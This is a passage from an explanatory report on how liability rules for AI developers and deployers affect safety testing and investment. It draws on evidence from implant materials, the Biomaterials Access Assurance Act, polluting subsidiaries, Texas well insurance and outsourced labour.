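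Strict liability has the opposite problem when AI helps people who don't pay for it. If the $4 million service also gave other patients shorter waits worth $2 million to them, it would be worth running. The firms would still refuse, because they would pay for all the harm and could not charge for all the benefit. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or government subsidies could cover part of the harm in such cases. This seems better than lowering the damages because it keeps the victim's claim intact, though someone would have to estimate the benefits. Nguyen and colleagues accept slower deployment of generative AI in exchange for the stronger incentives that joint and several liability gives developers and deployers.

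Slower deployment does not always mean safer systems. Tsoy finds that adding liability, unlike redividing existing liability, has two effects. Firms invest more because accidents cost them more, but they also earn less from the technology and so have less reason to invest in it. The second effect matters most when much of the new liability is for harm that safety spending cannot reduce.

### When a test becomes evidence

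The analysis so far assumes that firms know their risks. Developers often have to look for them, and Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage them from looking. A test that reveals a flaw creates a record that the AI model could cause harm and that the developer knew. If an accident follows, a plaintiff can use the record to prove causation and to seek punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

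The risk of punitive damages can outweigh a large safety benefit from testing. Suppose the developer's $1 million of care begins with tests, and a record of what it knew would add $100 million in punitive damages if an accident still happened. When both firms take care, the chance of an accident is 3 percent, so the record adds $3 million to the developer's expected costs. Taking care now costs the developer $4 million and saves it $3.8 million, so it prefers not to test. This example is pessimistic, since a jury may well be lenient toward a developer that tested thoroughly and fixed what it found. The incentive to avoid testing is stronger for a developer that expects its tests to reveal problems it cannot fully fix.

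Manufacturers of drugs, chemicals and cars face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because developers face little comparable regulation, although California and New York now require leading developers to disclose some of their safety protocols. Society also relies heavily on developers to discover the risks because they employ much of the expertise.

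Switching to strict liability would not solve this, because evidence of what the developer knew could still increase the award. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more damaging to the developer, because the victim would need to prove little else.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalize developers for not looking for risks. A developer that injured someone would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for not hiring such experts. He also proposes penalizing a developer that failed to use a precaution already in use at a comparable company, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

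In the triage example, an extra $100 million penalty for failing to test would cost the developer $7 million on average, more than enough to reverse its decision. The penalty would deter a developer less if it could not pay or did not expect anyone to trace the accident to its model. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid finding out. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check that work before anyone is hurt.

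## What other industries show about moving liability along a supply chain

No studies yet seem to measure how developer or deployer liability affects spending on AI safety. The best evidence comes from older industries in which a court, a legislature or a wave of lawsuits suddenly changed which firm had to pay. Researchers can compare the firms or products that the change affected with similar ones that it did not.

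### When DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of material from DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars in total from the joints. Surgeons then noticed that the joints were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could still pay damages. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

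DuPont had long sold materials to implant makers on the understanding that the makers would judge the medical risks themselves. In January 1993, it sent them a letter, reproduced by Galasso and Luo, saying it was phasing out sales for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped in 1992, as lawsuits over silicone breast implants grew. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

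Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on invention. They used 46,645 US medical-device patents filed from 1985 to 1995 to compare implant technologies with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures had occurred. On average, each category of implant technology produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected, a fall of 36 percent. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in their preferred estimate. But they found no decline in patents for the polymers themselves, because the suppliers had much bigger markets elsewhere.

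Patients' fear of implants does not seem to explain the fall, because Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in hospital procedures that used implants, compared with other procedures. Implant makers' fear of lawsuits against themselves also seems an incomplete explanation, because US firms' implant patenting fell relative to that of foreign firms, which faced the same American product liability law but had easier access to suppliers abroad. The loss of suppliers is therefore a convincing explanation, though perhaps not the only one. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and companies at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate is rough and doesn't fully account for the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

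Their economic model explains why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose that the values clinics place on access to an AI model are spread evenly between zero and $100,000 a year, and that serving one more clinic costs the developer nothing. A developer without competitors would charge $50,000 a year, and half the clinics would buy. If each clinic brought the developer $40,000 a year in expected liability, the most profitable price would be $70,000, and only 30 percent would buy. If the expected liability were over $100,000, no clinic would pay enough to cover it, and the developer would stop selling to clinics.

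The model assumes that customers will not pay more when the supplier takes on the liability. This assumption is less realistic when both firms are solvent and the law only moves an existing liability from the clinic to the developer, because the clinic can then afford a higher fee.

### How far implants resemble AI

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. They expect it where a large supplier sells a general-purpose input to many markets, its customers are often small firms that might go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict or cover in a contract. The developer and the small clinic fit this description quite well, but with some important differences.

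| | Implant materials around 1990 | Foundation models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of suppliers** | A few dominant ones, and often no alternative | A few leading developers, plus others that publish weights |
| **Ease of switching** | Very costly, because a substitute might not suit the implant | Easier, though the clinic has to test its assistant again |
| **Value of the market to the supplier** | Tiny, at about 0.005 percent of polymer revenue from other industries | Probably much larger, since developers sell products made for health care |
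| **Who can see the defect** | Mostly the implant maker, which designs and tests the device | Often the developer, if the flaw comes from training |

A developer could leave the medical market even more cheaply than DuPont did, by changing its terms of use and blocking medical questions. If a liability rule drove developers out, clinics might turn to downloaded models, which could leave patients with a less closely supervised assistant.

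The difference in who can see the defect matters more for deciding who should pay. DuPont's record in court suggests that the problem was usually how Vitek used the material. The episode is therefore good evidence against exposing the supplier of a sound component to a decade of lawsuits, but much weaker evidence against making a developer pay for a flaw that its own tests revealed.

### A shield for suppliers

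Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. In the Act's findings, Congress wrote that suppliers had "very rarely been held liable" but had stopped selling anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. The component-parts rule already protected suppliers at trial, and the Act gave them a way to get out of lawsuits before trial.

Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers*, a company that supplies material for a medical implant is generally liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or its specifications and that failure caused the harm. The patient normally has to sue the implant's manufacturer as well. While a judge considers whether to dismiss the supplier from the case, the patient's lawyers usually cannot demand evidence from it. A court can still treat the supplier as the manufacturer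 if the two belong to the same corporate group and the actual manufacturer cannot pay.

Implant patenting recovered within four or five years of the Act. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also looked for other materials and offered their suppliers better indemnities and insurance.

An exact copy of this law would work badly for AI. Suppose the developer knew about the flaw, but its documentation didn't cover chest pain. The model would still meet every published specification, so the developer could be dismissed from the patient's lawsuit early. The law's limits on gathering evidence could also keep the patient from getting the developer's test records. An AI version should protect only developers that have disclosed the flaws they know about. Congress said that it did not mean to protect negligent suppliers, and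 the Act has a procedure for bringing a dismissed supplier back into a case.

Liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo review two earlier large studies in which more liability went with more innovation on average. In one, companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. In the other, medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to want safer devices. More recently, Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits over a medical device slowed new products in that category but not in others, and seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices. What happened to implants seems to show a risk in small markets with large suppliers worried about lawsuits, rather than a general rule.

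### Moving the danger to a firm that cannot pay

A company can also respond to liability by handing its dangerous work to a smaller one. If workers fall ill only many years after exposure to a hazard, the smaller company may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* by examining the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. They concluded that companies spinning off hazardous work may be a significant problem.

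This evidence is indirect, because the study counted new firms and did not measure illness, and small firms may have multiplied in those sectors for other reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) looked at pollution releases directly and found that strict liability made them less frequent and less severe. But smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, which suggests that they may have specialized in riskier production there, though their number had not necessarily grown. On this evidence, strict liability was worth having even though some of the danger may have moved to firms that were less able to pay damages.

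An AI business is easier to split into separate companies than a chemical plant. A developer could license its model to a thinly funded subsidiary that sells triage to clinics and builds little itself. Training a leading model costs far too much for a shell company, so the firm without assets would more likely be the one that sells or runs the product. But a patient whose chest pain the product misjudges could be harmed that same night, so a start-up would have less time to disappear before a claim than a firm whose workers fall ill twenty years later.

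Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, offer better evidence about cause and effect. They used a US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent more at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection than elsewhere. These subsidiaries had invested less in reducing pollution, rather than simply producing more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the fall in production-related abatement at 15 to 17 percent.

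The study supports the prediction that a rich firm will take less care of a risk once the law lets it leave the liability with a poorer one. How well this carries over to AI depends on whether one company owns the other. A parent company can tell its subsidiary to buy cleaner equipment, and a hospital group that owns its triage company has the same power, but an independent developer can only set conditions or refuse access. Pollution is also easier to measure than missed heart attacks. If a developer cut its testing budget by 15 percent, outsiders might not notice until patients were hurt, so customers and regulators would have less chance to object.

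A weaker study suggests the same. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. The extra layers may not have caused the increase, since chemical companies may put plants that are already dirty in distant subsidiaries.

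### Insurance for Texas oil and gas wells

Lawmakers can also require a firm to be able to pay for the harm it causes. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made oil and gas producers buy private insurance against damage that their own assets could not cover. According to UCSD's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, small firms run many wells, though each firm often has only one or a few, and the usual danger is polluted groundwater. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set each producer's premium based on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A careless producer with few assets therefore had to pay more to stay in business.

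Using state records, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and that these firms produced less. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks much of that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

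Such a law would require the clinic chain, which has $5 million in assets and faces a possible $100 million accident, to carry $95 million of cover. If the developer is careful, the chance of an accident is 6 percent without nurses and 3 percent with them. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would charge $5.7 million without nurses and $2.85 million with them. The nurses cost $500,000, so the chain would hire them if the insurer checked whether it had. The chain might also decide it could not afford the $2.85 million premium and close the service, much as some small producers in Texas cut back.

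The benefit of that for patients is less clear than it was for groundwater. In Texas, the larger producers had better records, but nobody knows whether a large hospital group runs an AI triage service more safely than a small clinic does. A clinic's patients may also have no other care at night.

AI deployers would also be harder to insure than producers. Insurers could look up a producer's past accidents, and a leak at one producer's well is little evidence that another's will leak. An AI deployer has hardly any claims history, and one flaw in a popular model could injure patients at hundreds of clinics in the same week. Some insurers have already added exclusions for generative AI. A legislature that required cover before insurers were willing to sell it would in effect ban the service. It could instead start by requiring modest cover for high-risk uses, and raise the amounts as insurers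 learned what the claims cost.

None of this would work well if deployers could avoid the requirement. An oil well stays in place, and the state knows who has permission to operate it, but a company abroad could offer triage using a downloaded model without telling any American regulator. The rule would therefore probably have to apply to the clinics and app stores that patients use.

### Injury rates among outsourced workers

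It is hard to tell from temporary workers' injury records how outsourcing affects safety. Suppose a warehouse replaces half its staff with agency workers, who then get hurt twice as often as the permanent staff. The warehouse might be taking less care of people whose insurance someone else pays for. But it might also be giving them the heavier jobs, and new arrivals know less about the building and its machines. Agency workers may also be less willing to report injuries, in which case the true gap would be bigger.

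Comparing injury rates alone therefore cannot isolate the effect of liability rules. A more convincing study would follow the same jobs at the same sites before and after a change in which firm pays, as Akey and Appel did for pollution. Even then, the lesson for AI would be limited. Agency workers can refuse a dangerous task or warn a colleague, and they are the ones a safer warehouse protects. When a clinic outsources triage to software, the people at risk are patients, who may not know about the outsourcing.

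The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon allow a better test using AI products themselves. The directive does not cover software released before it takes effect, so researchers could compare how firms test and update products released before and after that date. They would have to account for firms that rushed products out before the deadline, and for how quickly AI improves regardless of the directive. They would also need figures on safety spending for individual products, which developers and deployers rarely publish.
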